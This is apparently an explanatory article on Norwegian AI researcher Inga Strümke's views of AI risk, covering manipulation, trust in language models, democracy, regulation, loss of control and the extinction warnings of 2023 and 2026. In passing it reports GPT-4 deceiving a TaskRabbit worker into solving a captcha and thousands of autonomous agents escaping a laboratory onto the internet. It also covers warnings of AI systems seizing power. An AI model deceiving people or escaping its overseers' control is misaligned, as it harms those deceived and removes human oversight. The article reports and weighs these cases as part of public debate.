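# Inga Strümke on AI risk: present harms, loss of control and extinction warnings

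## Who Inga Strümke is, and the view of AI risk before ChatGPT

Inga Strümke is a Norwegian physicist who researches artificial intelligence at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She wrote *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think"), a bestselling introduction to AI, and is one of Norway's best-known voices on the subject. She has commented publicly on the dangers of AI since at least 2019. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, which is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce text. Several prominent researchers grew far more alarmed about AI in the months that followed. Before the launch, Strümke held that people had good reason to worry about what other people did with data, but no need to worry about machines taking over the world.

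### From particle physics to machine learning

Strümke took a master's degree in theoretical physics at NTNU in 2012 and has worked in IT security and in petrophysics, the study of rock and the fluids in it. In May 2019 she received a doctorate in particle physics. Her research used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, to study physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. According to *Inga Strumke*, a speaker biography from the data analysis conference series PyData, her invited talks covered how to interpret the output of such programs as probabilities and how uncertain that output is.

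She brought this physicist's concern to business audiences, telling them that anyone who uses these models in decisions should look critically at the underlying statistics. Suppose a bank's model rates a customer as 80 per cent likely to repay a loan. That figure is only as reliable as the records behind it and the checks the developers ran afterwards, so a loan officer who treats it as a fact about the customer is misreading it.

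After her doctorate, Strümke worked at the consulting firm PwC as a manager for machine learning and responsible use of AI. By July 2021 she had a post in engineering cybernetics at NTNU and another at SimulaMet, a research centre in Oslo. By March 2022 she was in NTNU's computer science department. She is now an associate professor at the Norwegian Open AI Lab, which belongs to NTNU, not OpenAI. Much of her research concerns explainable AI, which covers methods for working out what a trained model has learned and why it gives its answers.

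The publisher Kagge Forlag had the idea for *Maskiner som tenker* and approached Strümke, who wrote for six months and then spent three more revising with the editors, as she told Norwegian SciTech News in a September 2024 interview, *The danger of AI is that it's so good*. "I saw it as an opportunity to get a proper overview of the field," she said. By spring 2024 the book had spent a year on the Norwegian booksellers' bestseller list, so it must have come out by spring 2023, and Strümke must have started writing it before ChatGPT existed. It has reached tens of thousands of readers. The book introduces the field rather than warning about it, and is based on the idea that ordinary readers can understand how these machines work, a point she was still making in 2026.

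In 2026 Strümke won the Akademikerprisen, a prize of 200,000 kroner and a sculpture that the Norwegian union confederation Akademikerne gives for research, public communication or contributions to academic freedom. Rognsvåg (2026) reported the award on 1 October in *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*, for kode24, a Norwegian news site for programmers. The head of the jury, Håkon Skard, credited Strümke with moving the debate away from industry hype and popular fear, towards critical understanding. Strümke said that AI is not magic, that people can understand it, and that it is the most potent digital technology anyone has made. She added that most frontier research happens behind closed doors, so the public depends on what companies choose to tell and on former employees who warn of an existential threat. She accepted the prize in Oslo on 22 October with a speech about democracy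 and human knowledge, which Akademikerne printed in full as *Kunnskap i hodene til mennesker er viktigere enn noen gang før*.

### Three kinds of risk and how to rank them

Arguments about whether AI is "dangerous" often go wrong because the speakers have different dangers in mind.

Present harms are damage that AI does or enables now, such as manipulation, bias, loss of privacy, misplaced trust and concentration of power. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) opens with the standard example of a tool that guides hiring decisions and discriminates against minorities.

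Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or the processes those systems run. This can happen without any machine turning against people. For example, a grid operator might hand the balancing of the electricity supply to AI and lay off the engineers who used to do it by hand. If the software later starts making bad decisions, nobody can switch it off without cutting off the country's electricity.

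Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to shape its future. An AI system could cause extinction by designing a pathogen capable of killing everyone. It could do so by itself or on a terrorist's instructions, so extinction does not strictly require a loss of control first. A loss of control also need not end in extinction, since the grid operator could hire its engineers back, though at great expense.

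A person can rank these dangers by how likely they are, how bad they would be, or what anyone can do about them now, and the order may differ each time. Take someone who is almost certain that a particular hiring tool will treat ten thousand applicants unfairly this year, and who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a hundred. The hiring tool ranks first by likelihood, and extinction ranks first by severity. Extinction also ranks first if they multiply likelihood by the number of people affected, since one per cent of eight billion lives is eighty million. The same person might still reasonably work on hiring tools, because an auditor can test one now and nobody has a comparable test for extinction.

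So someone who says "we need not worry about extinction" may mean that it is improbable, that it is far off, or that nothing people could do today would affect it.

### The talks of 2019 and 2020

The ambiguity matters for Strümke's best-known line from the PwC years: "We don't need to worry about a future artificial intelligence going rogue". It appears in *AI and ethics*, the summary of a talk for Oslo Big Data Day, a technology conference. The concerns were instead how people share data, use it and apply their ethics. The summary was hopeful ("We can definitely play it right") but described the challenges as "subtle and complex". Speakers usually supply such summaries themselves, though an organiser may have trimmed this one.

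The summary is undated but most likely comes from the winter of 2019–20. The biography beneath it mentions Strümke's doctorate of May 2019 and says Strümke currently works at PwC. That rules out the conference's 2019 edition, which took place on 19 March according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Oslo Big Data Day 2019*. The next edition was scheduled for 18 March 2020, according to the school's *Oslo Big Data Day 2020*, and the biography matches, almost word for word, the one PyData used for a conference in December 2019. Strümke may never have given the talk as planned. On 10 March 2020 the business school, as host, cancelled all external events because of the coronavirus, and the organisers eventually moved the conference to 9 March 2021, according to Oslo Big Data Day's *Corona virus update*.

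A second statement comes from the abstract for a talk Strümke gave at the PyData conference in Warsaw. PyData's *Conference Schedule* lists the talk for Friday 13 December 2019, and PyVideo's *Keynote*, a listing of the recording, shows that it was a keynote. The abstract, *Machine Learning can't do the thinking*, said the talk would explain why "we (unfortunately) should not worry about AGI" but should think hard about data and AI ethics. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. The abstract added that people would "probably not have the privilege to worry about AGI in the near future".

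"Unfortunately" and "privilege" are odd words to use about a catastrophe. They make AGI sound like a luxury problem for a field much more advanced than AI was in 2019. The wording expresses a hedged judgement ("probably", "near future") about likelihood and timing. It leaves severity open, since someone can think AGI is distant and still think it would be a disaster. The Oslo summary sounds more categorical, but if Strümke wrote it within a few months of the Warsaw abstract, she probably meant the same thing in both. Neither text gives a probability or a number of years for "near".

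The Warsaw abstract also included an offer to show "how to achieve world domination using data like the Medici family used numbers". The Medici were bankers in Renaissance Florence who turned financial skill into political power. The joke is about a person using data to take over the world, not a machine with plans of its own.

A later speaker biography, Norway Summit's *Inga Strümke*, expresses the same optimism about ethics. It says AI can help people drive cars and detect cancer, and even help to "solve the optimisation problem of human ethics", with the condition "If we play it right." The biography is also undated, but it describes her as a researcher at NTNU with a part-time post at Simula, which fits 2021 or 2022.

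This early record is thin, consisting of two research papers that Strümke co-wrote and these three promotional texts of a few sentences each. She was certainly saying more at the time, because the 2019 biography mentions numerous essays and appearances on national radio and television, any of which might change this account. An interview with the newspaper Dagsavisen falls just outside the period, as Norsk Regnesentral's *Å lure en robot, det er viktig det* (2022) dates it to 12 December 2022, twelve days after ChatGPT's launch.

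### What the papers treat as the danger

The papers have room for argument that the conference texts lacked. In July 2021 Strümke published the paper on hiring tools with Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen and Vince Madai of the Charité hospital in Berlin, who had spoken on AI ethics in Warsaw the day before Strümke's keynote. They asked why unethical AI keeps spreading despite the many ethical guidelines.

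Their answer begins with the developers of the hiring tool, who notice that it discriminates. Correcting it may make the product perform worse. They tell their managers, who may shrug or threaten to replace them. Strümke and her colleagues say this is a generalised version of many real conversations with developers who approached them at conferences and asked whether to risk their jobs. They call this a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but doing so harms each individual so much that they refrain. Society wants ethical AI, the company wants to profit and survive in its market, and the developer wants ethical AI but puts staying employed first.

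Companies face the same trap. A firm that slows down for an ethical review, or drops a product, may lose ground to competitors that do neither. To illustrate the pressure, the authors cite a forecast from PwC, Strümke's former employer, that AI could add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030.

As a remedy they propose a binding professional code like the one in medicine. A doctor who refuses to do something unethical can point to the code, and the employer will struggle to find another doctor willing to do it. They also want legislation, but they expect it to arrive after the harm and companies to look for loopholes. The comparison with medicine is weakened by the fact that anyone may write software, while a doctor needs a licence and can lose it.

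The harms they list are discriminatory models trained on historical data, mass surveillance with facial recognition, news feeds that create echo chambers and foster extremism, and autonomous weapons. They describe all of these as already in use or in production, so even the weapons, which might bring the word "rogue" to mind, count as present harms. But the mechanism, competition that puts whoever slows down at a disadvantage, would work the same way if the product were dangerous to everyone instead of unfair to some.

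In March 2022, *Explainability for identification of vulnerable groups in machine learning models* (Strümke and Slavkovik, 2022) addressed a more specific concern, the danger that companies use machine learning to find people at a weak moment and exploit them. The law protects certain groups permanently, by race for example, but vulnerability comes and goes. The paper defines a vulnerable group as people who, for some good reason, may have special difficulty making autonomous choices or may not be in full control of their actions. Almost anyone can belong to such a group in the wrong circumstances.

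They build the case from existing research. Other scientists had trained models on Twitter data that could separate users with depression, bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder from control users. Clinical studies had found that depression often occurs with poor impulse control, including compulsive buying; in one of them, 29 per cent of depressed patients also had an impulse control disorder. There was also commercial interest. A leaked Facebook document, reported on by the newspaper The Australian in 2017, described how the platform could identify users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure", and pick out moments when they needed a confidence boost. The document is evidence of what the company could do and whom it hoped to interest, but it does not establish how many advertisers took up the offer or what happened to the teenagers.

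Strümke and Slavkovik also concede that much of this research uses online behaviour as a stand-in for a diagnosis, and that the resulting models often do badly on new groups of people. That is a good reason to keep the models out of clinics. It is less reassuring about advertising, because an advertiser does not need a diagnosis and can make money from a guess slightly better than chance.

The technical argument is that nobody could reliably catch a model doing this. A model trained only to predict who will click on a shopping advert at three in the morning might single out depressed people without anyone at the company asking for that or knowing about it. Standard fairness tests compare how often a model gives good outcomes to groups named in advance, so they miss a group that exists only for a few bad weeks. Individuals cannot run the tests either, because they almost never see the decisions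 about other people. The authors argued that no existing method in explainable AI, Strümke's own field, was adequate. A suitable method would have to show which exact combination of features marks out each group the model has found, and make the model's internal variables comparable with known signs of vulnerability. As a stopgap, the authors proposed comparing prediction models with one another.

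## Manipulation, misplaced trust and concentrated power

The 2022 paper on vulnerable groups was about companies that might catch people at a weak moment. In September 2024, Strümke described a problem that affects almost everyone with a phone. She told Norwegian SciTech News that entertainment services and social media learn what each user likes and supply more of it, until people notice that they have spent much longer on TikTok or YouTube than they meant to. "This is worse than coercion," she said, because the services know people so well "that you simply can't resist".

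The comparison makes some sense. A person under coercion knows that somebody is forcing them and can resent it or complain, while someone scrolling through videos gets what they want every few seconds and has nothing to complain about until the evening is gone. The comparison is still an exaggeration, since people do delete these apps. Strümke herself hardly uses social media, apart from Instagram.

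Privacy matters here because a service needs data about a person to predict what will hold that person's attention. Almost everyone has clicked the button that permits the collection, Strümke said, "and then it becomes legal". An edited version of the interview, Science Norway's *AI expert*, presents the remarks on data as the journalist's narration, so the wording may not be Strümke's own. Both versions put "worse than coercion" in quotation marks. Bias, the standard example in the 2021 paper, hardly comes up, except in a fact box on the EU's AI Act, which lists recruitment among the high-risk uses.

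SAP Press markets *Machines That Think*, the English edition of *Maskiner som tenker*, on similar concerns. Its sales page opens by describing AI that "recommends what we watch, curates what we read", and asks what happens when people entrust more of their lives to such machines. Strümke wanted readers with any level of knowledge to be able to follow the book, although her editor was sceptical at first. She gave her reason in ASUG's *The Computational History and Foundation Behind Today's AI*, an article for users of SAP's business software, saying that "AI affects all of society".

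In 2024 Strümke also worried about students, who she said learn little if they leave nearly all of the work to AI. The temptation to do so has grown since then. In the headline of a July 2026 interview by Lea Trong-Johansen for the technology site digi.no, Strümke called AI agents far better than most master's students. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. A student who has an agent write a thesis may well get a better thesis, and a university that grades only the thesis will not notice how little the student learned.

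In her October 2026 prize speech, Strümke put the same problem to researchers. Machines may one day answer questions about the universe that physicists could not, and people would then only read the solution. She asked whether knowledge is valuable when someone can use it or only because people have it, and left the question open. One practical answer is that people who cannot do the work themselves have trouble telling when the machine has done it badly.

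### How far to trust a language model

Strümke has for some time warned against trusting language models too much. She told the newspaper VG that ChatGPT is "a language model, not an information model", and that rewording a question can change the answer. Her warning became the subject of a public disagreement in August 2026 at Arendalsuka, an annual week of political meetings in Arendal. The financial company Storebrand held a debate on AI there, and the speakers included Strümke and John Markus Lervik, the founder of the software company Cognite.

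Strümke held that a language model is probabilistic, meaning that it draws its output from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Lervik argued that a company can build controlled solutions on its own data and automate its work without the uncertainty of an open chatbot. Strümke objected that such a solution would still be probabilistic. Lervik disagreed, saying that the language model can coordinate the work while the answers come from the company's own data.

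The account comes from Ruud (2026), in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver* ("Strümke is right about the language model, but exaggerates"), an opinion piece for the Norwegian edition of Computerworld. Lasse Ruud, who watched the debate on a stream, is the chief executive of the AI company PowerAI. He has worked for more than 15 years with search in company data and, later, with language models on top of it. So he has relevant experience and a commercial interest in businesses trusting such systems. He complains that managers who hear that language models give more or less random answers will be afraid to use them.

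Ruud's example is an employee who asks, "How much does customer Hansen owe us right now?" The language model should work out what the employee wants and start a controlled lookup in the accounting system, not produce a figure itself. If the system returns 143,762 kroner, the employee should see exactly that number, though the model may word the sentence around it differently each time.

This is a good answer to the fear that a chatbot will invent a debt, but some uncertainty remains because the model still has to turn the question into a lookup. Hansen is one of the most common surnames in Norway, so the model could choose the wrong one. If it picks the right customer and account 99 times in 100, a department that asks 500 such questions a day gets five wrong balances, each an exact figure from the real accounts. An employee is more likely to believe a precise number that belongs to another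 Hansen than a vague answer.

A careful developer can reduce this too, for example by making the program list every Hansen and ask the employee to choose. That is the kind of control Lervik had in mind, and when the employee asks for a balance, it can bring the error close to zero. It helps much less when the employee asks whether the company should give Hansen more credit. No field in the database holds the answer, so the model has to weigh documents, and its conclusion can vary.

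Ruud accepts most of this. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and the language model then answers from what it finds. He concedes that this does not make the model deterministic, since the search may bring up the wrong document, the data may be poor, and the model may misread the material. He therefore wants critical data to come from known sources, important actions to follow fixed rules, and a person to make the final decision when the stakes are high enough. He concludes that Strümke is right about the model and Lervik more right about what businesses can build.

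That seems fair, although a probabilistic component can be part of a dependable system if the rest of the system limits the damage it can do, much as banks rely on clerks who sometimes mistype. But somebody has to build and pay for those limits, and a manager who has heard that the problem is gone has less reason to do either. Repeatable answers would not be enough, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

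### Democracy without friction

In the prize speech, whose text Akademikerne printed, Strümke turned from AI's effects on individuals to its effects on democracy. She argued that disruptive events expose hidden assumptions. The pandemic showed how important school is as a social setting, and how many foreign workers Norwegian society had failed to include. In her view, AI as a consumer technology is now exposing assumptions on which democracy rests.

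The argument begins with friction, Strümke's word for the time, skill or labour that political acts used to require. If a municipality asks for views on a new road and forty people each spend an evening writing a letter, the politicians learn that forty people care. Once a language model can write four thousand different letters in an afternoon for one resident or one construction firm, the politicians can no longer judge from the letters how many people care. But friction also kept some people out, such as newcomers with poor Norwegian or parents with no free evenings, who can now send a well-written letter for the first time.

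The next assumption is that people have a fairly synchronised picture of the world and take part in one public debate. Strümke said that with personalised content, everyone can live with the description of reality they like best, and there are hundreds of thousands of debates that nobody has an overview of. The mechanism is plausible, though the number is rhetorical and she did not establish how many people actually live this way. Two neighbours who watched the same evening news could argue about a tax because both had heard of it. If their feeds never show them the same event, they can't respond to each other's arguments about it.

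The last assumption is that persuasion was limited by how many people were available to do it. A party that wanted to talk to every voter needed thousands of volunteers. In 2024 Strümke said that influencing an election no longer takes a large organisation: "All you need is enough computers." At the time she was undecided about whether this was completely new. By October 2026 she was more definite, and said that research now shows that language models are better than humans at persuading people.

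Two large experiments from 2025 support part of that claim. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate a topic online with either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some human and GPT-4 opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those facts had 81 per cent higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without them. Without them, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

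Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) reported a far larger test in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalisation made little difference here. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The experiment did not compare the models with human persuaders.

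Strümke's argument does not depend on language models being more persuasive than people. If a model is as persuasive as a volunteer and costs almost nothing to run, the supply of volunteers no longer limits persuasion. A bigger difficulty is that participants in both experiments had agreed to a political conversation. Most voters have not, and their attention is still scarce. Such experiments also don't measure the Russian strategy that Strümke described in 2024, which is to bombard people with conflicting information until they are fed up, because voters can tire of the news and stop following it without changing their opinions.

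In the speech, Strümke also said that when Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres two weeks before, activity disappeared from many political accounts on X. She did not say which accounts or how many. If this happened as she described, the most likely explanation is that somebody ran those accounts from Russia. It would not show that language models wrote the posts, because a strike that cuts off a data centre can also cut off human operators. It also would not show whether the posts persuaded anyone.

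The platforms hold most of the data that could settle such questions. *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (Forskning.no, 2026), an article by the research institute SINTEF, is about malicious AI swarms, which are large groups of AI-run accounts that act together. In it, a researcher warned that the lack of insight into the platforms has itself become a threat.

### The system around the technology

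Strümke summed up her position in the speech with a line she says she often uses: "it isn't the technology that is scary, but the system it works in". For example, the same recommendation methods can find a useful article for a doctor or keep a fourteen-year-old awake until two in the morning. The outcome depends on how the program's owner earns money, and an owner who sells advertising earns it from the time people spend using the program.

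Strümke's 2021 paper on the social dilemma had already explained unethical AI without relying on malicious actors. In the 2024 interview, she said that people are not stupid individually, but that "our systems and the organization of our communities are not always that smart". In her view, AI is sometimes part of that problem and could also be part of the solution. She could not think of a field where it would not be useful. Asked whether she was an optimist or a pessimist, she said she was never in between, and that things could "end up going to hell" or turn out really well.

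In the speech she applied the idea to power, saying that AI is helping to concentrate power and capital and is shaping society in ways that frighten people and that she doubts a majority would have chosen. She later brought up OpenAI's release of 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October 2026, more than a researcher like her could expect to write in a lifetime. They included solutions to some of the oldest problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. She used the release to ask whether AI can find entirely new knowledge and did not connect it to power, but it fits her concern. Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the models that did the work, so one company decided which results the rest of the world would see and when.

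Akademikerne also paraphrased her as warning of ever closer ties between large technology companies and governments. A state that runs its hospitals and defence on one company's models will find it hard to fine that company, let alone ban its product.

Still, the division between technology and system is less clear than her line suggests. The technology itself contributes to the concentration of power, because the most advanced models take enormous amounts of money and computing power to train, which favours a few rich owners under almost any set of laws. Strümke also said in the same speech that people will probably not remain masters of the digital world, a worry about the technology as well as its owners.

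### Rules, and Norway's lack of influence

Strümke supports AI rules, but said in 2024, "I'm not a fan of regulation for regulation's sake." When the interviewer asked whether it would matter if Europe had no AI rules, she replied that people could also ignore traffic rules and drive as fast as they liked for a short time, until something went horribly wrong. She added that AI is a very strong commercial force, and that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days.

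The comparison works best as an answer to the social dilemma. A speed limit applies to every driver, so nobody falls behind by obeying it. A law that applies to every company would likewise protect a firm that stops to fix a discriminatory hiring tool. The comparison works less well across borders, because the Trondheim police can stop a driver in Trondheim, but the company behind a chatbot may be in California.

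Strümke favours the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some uses, including certain kinds of manipulation, and sets strict requirements for AI in areas such as health care, education and recruitment. "We shouldn't have AI that exploits people's weaknesses," she said of the Act. A foreword to the German edition of her book, which the bookseller Lehmanns has put online, praises the EU for regulating the use of the technology instead of the technology itself. This fits her view that the danger lies in how AI is used.

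The Act may not do much about her main example, the use of personal data to keep people in front of a screen for hours. She thought the Act could make this harder, but its ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, and a company can argue that an evening lost to TikTok falls short of that.

Asked what would stop China or the United States from gaining an advantage through laxer rules, Strümke answered, "Nothing." But she called it a myth that only the EU regulates AI, and said that the United States already had 58 regulations across its states. She also expected other countries to copy the EU, as many did with its data protection law, the GDPR. She held up a USB-C cable as another example, since the EU had made it the standard for chargers despite protests from technology companies. The cable is a weaker precedent than the GDPR, because making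 different chargers for different continents is a nuisance for a manufacturer, whereas a software company can switch off a feature in Europe and keep it everywhere else.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts most of its market rules through the European Economic Area. In June 2025 the government sent a draft law applying the AI Act in Norway out for consultation, aiming for it to take effect in 2026. Norway had no vote on these rules, which lends some support to Strümke's claim in the 2026 speech that Norway influences no part of global AI development. "I'm not saying that we hypothetically can't, just that we don't," Strümke added. Norway does have means that most small countries lack, such as a sovereign wealth fund that owns shares in most of the large technology companies, though a small shareholder does not decide what they build.

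She concluded that Norway cannot rely only on protecting itself and must also steer itself in the direction it wants. She did not set out a programme in the speech, but said the task goes beyond a research institute here and there, because AI affects the economy, jobs, energy and public debate at once. Her most concrete demand, in the statement Rognsvåg reported, is that independent researchers take on the crucial task of giving society knowledge that those who profit from the technology do not control.

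Others in Norway put more emphasis on building AI. Ishita Barua, a doctor and associate professor of AI at the University of Agder, told Eliassen (2026), in *Norge i kappløp mot USA og Kina*, that Europe has the resources for AI but has not dared to invest. She thinks it is possible to build without "tech oligarchs". The two views are compatible, since a country with no influence on AI today could decide to pay for some. But European companies would face the same competition that Strümke and her co-authors described in 2021, and European ownership alone would not make them slow down for an ethical review.

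## Loss of control and the warnings of extinction

The competition that Strümke and her co-authors described in 2021 also underlies the most serious warnings about AI. A company that would fall behind its competitors by slowing down has a reason to build increasingly capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. People who debate these warnings tend to ask whether AI will "take over", which combines three claims: that machines will turn against people, that people will lose control without any hostile machine, and that humanity may die out. Strümke has dismissed the idea of killer robots, expects people to lose control of the digital world, and has left open whether humanity could die out.

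### Killer robots

The dismissal comes from the September 2024 interview with Norwegian SciTech News, and the words are the journalist's. According to the introduction, Strümke "does not believe" that AI will use killer robots to take over the world, but under the later heading "No Terminator, but…", the journalist writes that she is not worried that such robots will "soon" take over. The second wording is weaker because it leaves open a later takeover. It is also closer to the 2019 abstract, where the reason for not worrying about AGI was that it was not near.

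A killer robot is also the easiest kind of hostile machine to dismiss. Software does not need a body if it can get people to do things for it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) mentions that GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The Oslo talk summary from Strümke's PwC years dismissed any AI "going rogue", which would include hostile software, but the summary is almost seven years old.

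In *Dommedag og andre gode forretningsmodellar*, a September 2026 commentary for the public broadcaster NRK, Nyhus (2026) called the Hugging Face incident the most concrete AI scare so far. Nyhus wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, thousands of autonomous agents broke out of a laboratory and onto the internet, where they caused a good deal of trouble.

Two Norwegian professors interpreted such escapes differently in *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga*, an NRK article of 13 September (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026). Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, said the agents are only code but behave like systems that could threaten people as an adversary would. Wig had earlier compared runaway AI to an encounter with a hostile civilisation. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, agreed with much of this but thought that giving the agents human qualities went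 too far. Goodwin said developers build them to work with other agents and to try to hack, so they manage to hack when someone sets them to do it.

The remedy for such hacks depends on which professor is right. Developers have to change the agents' goals if the agents are hostile, but they need stricter limits on where agents can act and more careful instructions if the agents are doing their assigned job in the wrong place. Goodwin describes a failure of control in which the agents are not hostile, and Strümke's most recent warning is similar.

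### No longer master of the house

In her prize speech of 22 October 2026, which Akademikerne printed, Strümke said that people made the digital world to simplify, automate and communicate, and have now made a technology that is native to it. She said it is probably "only a matter of time before we are no longer master" of the house. "Probably" translates the Norwegian *nok*, a mild word that can also mean "I suppose". She did not say when this would happen, or who or what would be master instead.

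She also gave no example, but the word "native" suggests one. A person deals with the digital world through a screen, at reading speed. A shop's AI agents could answer ten thousand customers and negotiate prices with suppliers' agents while the manager is away. If the prices go wrong, the manager sees the result but may not be able to tell which exchange caused it, or stop the agents without closing the shop. This is a loss of control even if none of the agents has a harmful goal. In her next sentence, Strümke repeated that the system is scary and the technology is not, which fits this reading better than one in which machines revolt.

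Strümke was talking about the digital world in this remark and did not mention extinction. Hospitals, payments and the electricity supply all run on software, so trouble in the digital world would also affect the physical one. But people keep some physical means of control, such as pulling out a cable or going back to paper records for a week, though this would be very disruptive. An argument that losing control of the digital world would lead to everyone's death needs several more steps, and Strümke gave none of them in that passage.

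Her prediction is still bolder than it may sound. Six weeks earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had given a similar warning. Kræmer and Rønning reported that he feared AI could end up taking over the whole internet. He described a danger that a slower pace might avert, whereas Strümke described what will probably happen. But she predicted only that people would cease to be in charge, not that AI would take over.

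Elsewhere in the speech she said that "we are shaping the future now" and that she had a feeling there was not much room to make mistakes or to wait and see. In Akademikerne's account, the quotation follows her warning about ever closer ties between technology companies and governments, so the mistake she had in mind could just as well be a state making itself dependent on one supplier as an AI catastrophe. Her remark leaves some room for mistakes, but it rules out a policy of waiting until the dangers are clear.

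### How capable Strümke thinks AI is

In 2019 Strümke's calm about AGI depended on its being far away, so how near she now thinks it is matters. The best indication is the July 2026 interview with Trong-Johansen. Its headline describes AI agents as far ahead of most master's students, but the milder summary beneath it describes AI as ahead of an ordinary master's student. Editors shorten quotations for headlines, so the summary may be closer to what she meant.

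Even that is a large claim. A master's student in computer science spends months reading papers, writing programs, running experiments and explaining the results. In 2019, an agent that could outperform an ordinary student at these tasks would have looked a lot like the AGI that Strümke then thought distant, at least for work done on a computer.

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes on any given task, so it is not automatically more dangerous. But people are tempted to give it more tasks, and its results are harder to check. A professor can easily find the flaws in a thesis worse than one they would have written. Finding them in a better thesis takes longer, and after twenty good ones in a row the professor may stop looking. Strümke had not come to think of the systems as dependable. A month after the interview, in the Arendalsuka debate that Ruud criticised, she was still insisting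 that language models are probabilistic.

She was more guarded about OpenAI's manuscripts of 6 October. In her speech sixteen days later, she said that the proofs had not yet been confirmed. She said they might rely too heavily on other mathematicians' work, as an advance on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow perhaps had a few weeks earlier, or might only compile available information. One of the 6 October results has since received strong support. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) wrote in "The Mathocalypse" that OpenAI had published a method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer steps than the standard method. According to Andreas Maier (December 2026) in "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...", OpenAI published a larger improvement on 24 November, and a computer has checked the proof.

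Strümke called such questions important but wanted to look beyond them. Suppose, she said, that AI models can not only spot connections people have missed but also understand something new about reality. "What then?" She was concerned about what would become of human knowledge, but the question also bears on control. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line even if no person could have found it, but nobody has a comparable check for a new way of running the electricity grid. If an AI system proposed one that no engineer understood, the operator would have to trust it or reject it.

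### The open letters of 2023

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 made these dangers front-page news. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the pause letter in March. The letter, reprinted in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), warns of a race to build digital minds "that no one can control" and of "loss of control of our civilization". The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale. More than 30,000 people had signed by the end of May, according to MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*.

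The extinction statement, a single sentence, followed on 30 May. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

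The pause letter is mainly about control and proposes a specific measure, while the extinction statement proposes no measure and gives no probability. Someone who thinks no government could enforce a pause might therefore sign only the statement, and someone who finds extinction far-fetched might still want the pause. The organisers of both denied neglecting present harms. The Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power deeply concerning, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that societies can manage several risks at once.

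It is unclear whether Strümke signed either text or commented on it that spring. Her name on the pause letter would not be quite conclusive, because the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names to the early list. Its absence would be even weaker evidence, since researchers may not sign because of the wording or because nobody asked them. Strümke almost certainly finished the first edition of *Maskiner som tenker* before the pause letter came out, so the book does not help. She also appeared on a popular Norwegian podcast, and Norsk Regnesentral's listing, *Wolfgang Wee Uncut podcast*, includes "the race" among topics such as privacy, chatbots, art and bad jokes. This may well be the race the pause letter was about, but the listing does not give her opinion of it.

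### The warnings of September 2026

The second wave of warnings came from inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left out of fear that AI could wipe out humanity before 2030, and wrote that there would soon be superhuman systems able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on making models do what people intend, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) noted in "AISN #81" that Hubinger judged the current models to be low-risk. Amodei then wrote that development had to go more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

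Norwegian journalists asked many experts about the warnings. NRK quoted Wig and Goodwin, and its debate programme Debatten brought in others on 17 September. It is unclear whether Strümke responded to Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei at the time.

Ishita Barua, who wants Europe to build more AI of its own, questioned the motive behind the warnings. In *Mener dommedagsprofetier gagner KI-selskapene* (Suvatne and Reisjå, 2026), she said that they came just as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that no other industry could raise money by calling its own product dangerous. Her argument is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says before a share sale, but it is weaker against Coxon, who had just resigned. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. Barua also objected to the timetable. Ludvig Lilleby Johansson, who chairs the Norwegian non-profit Tryggere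 KI ("Safer AI"), had said that AI could take over the world and wipe out humanity within three to five years if nobody acts. Barua called this hair-raising and asked for more evidence. Johansson agreed that it was hair-raising, but said people still had to do something about it.

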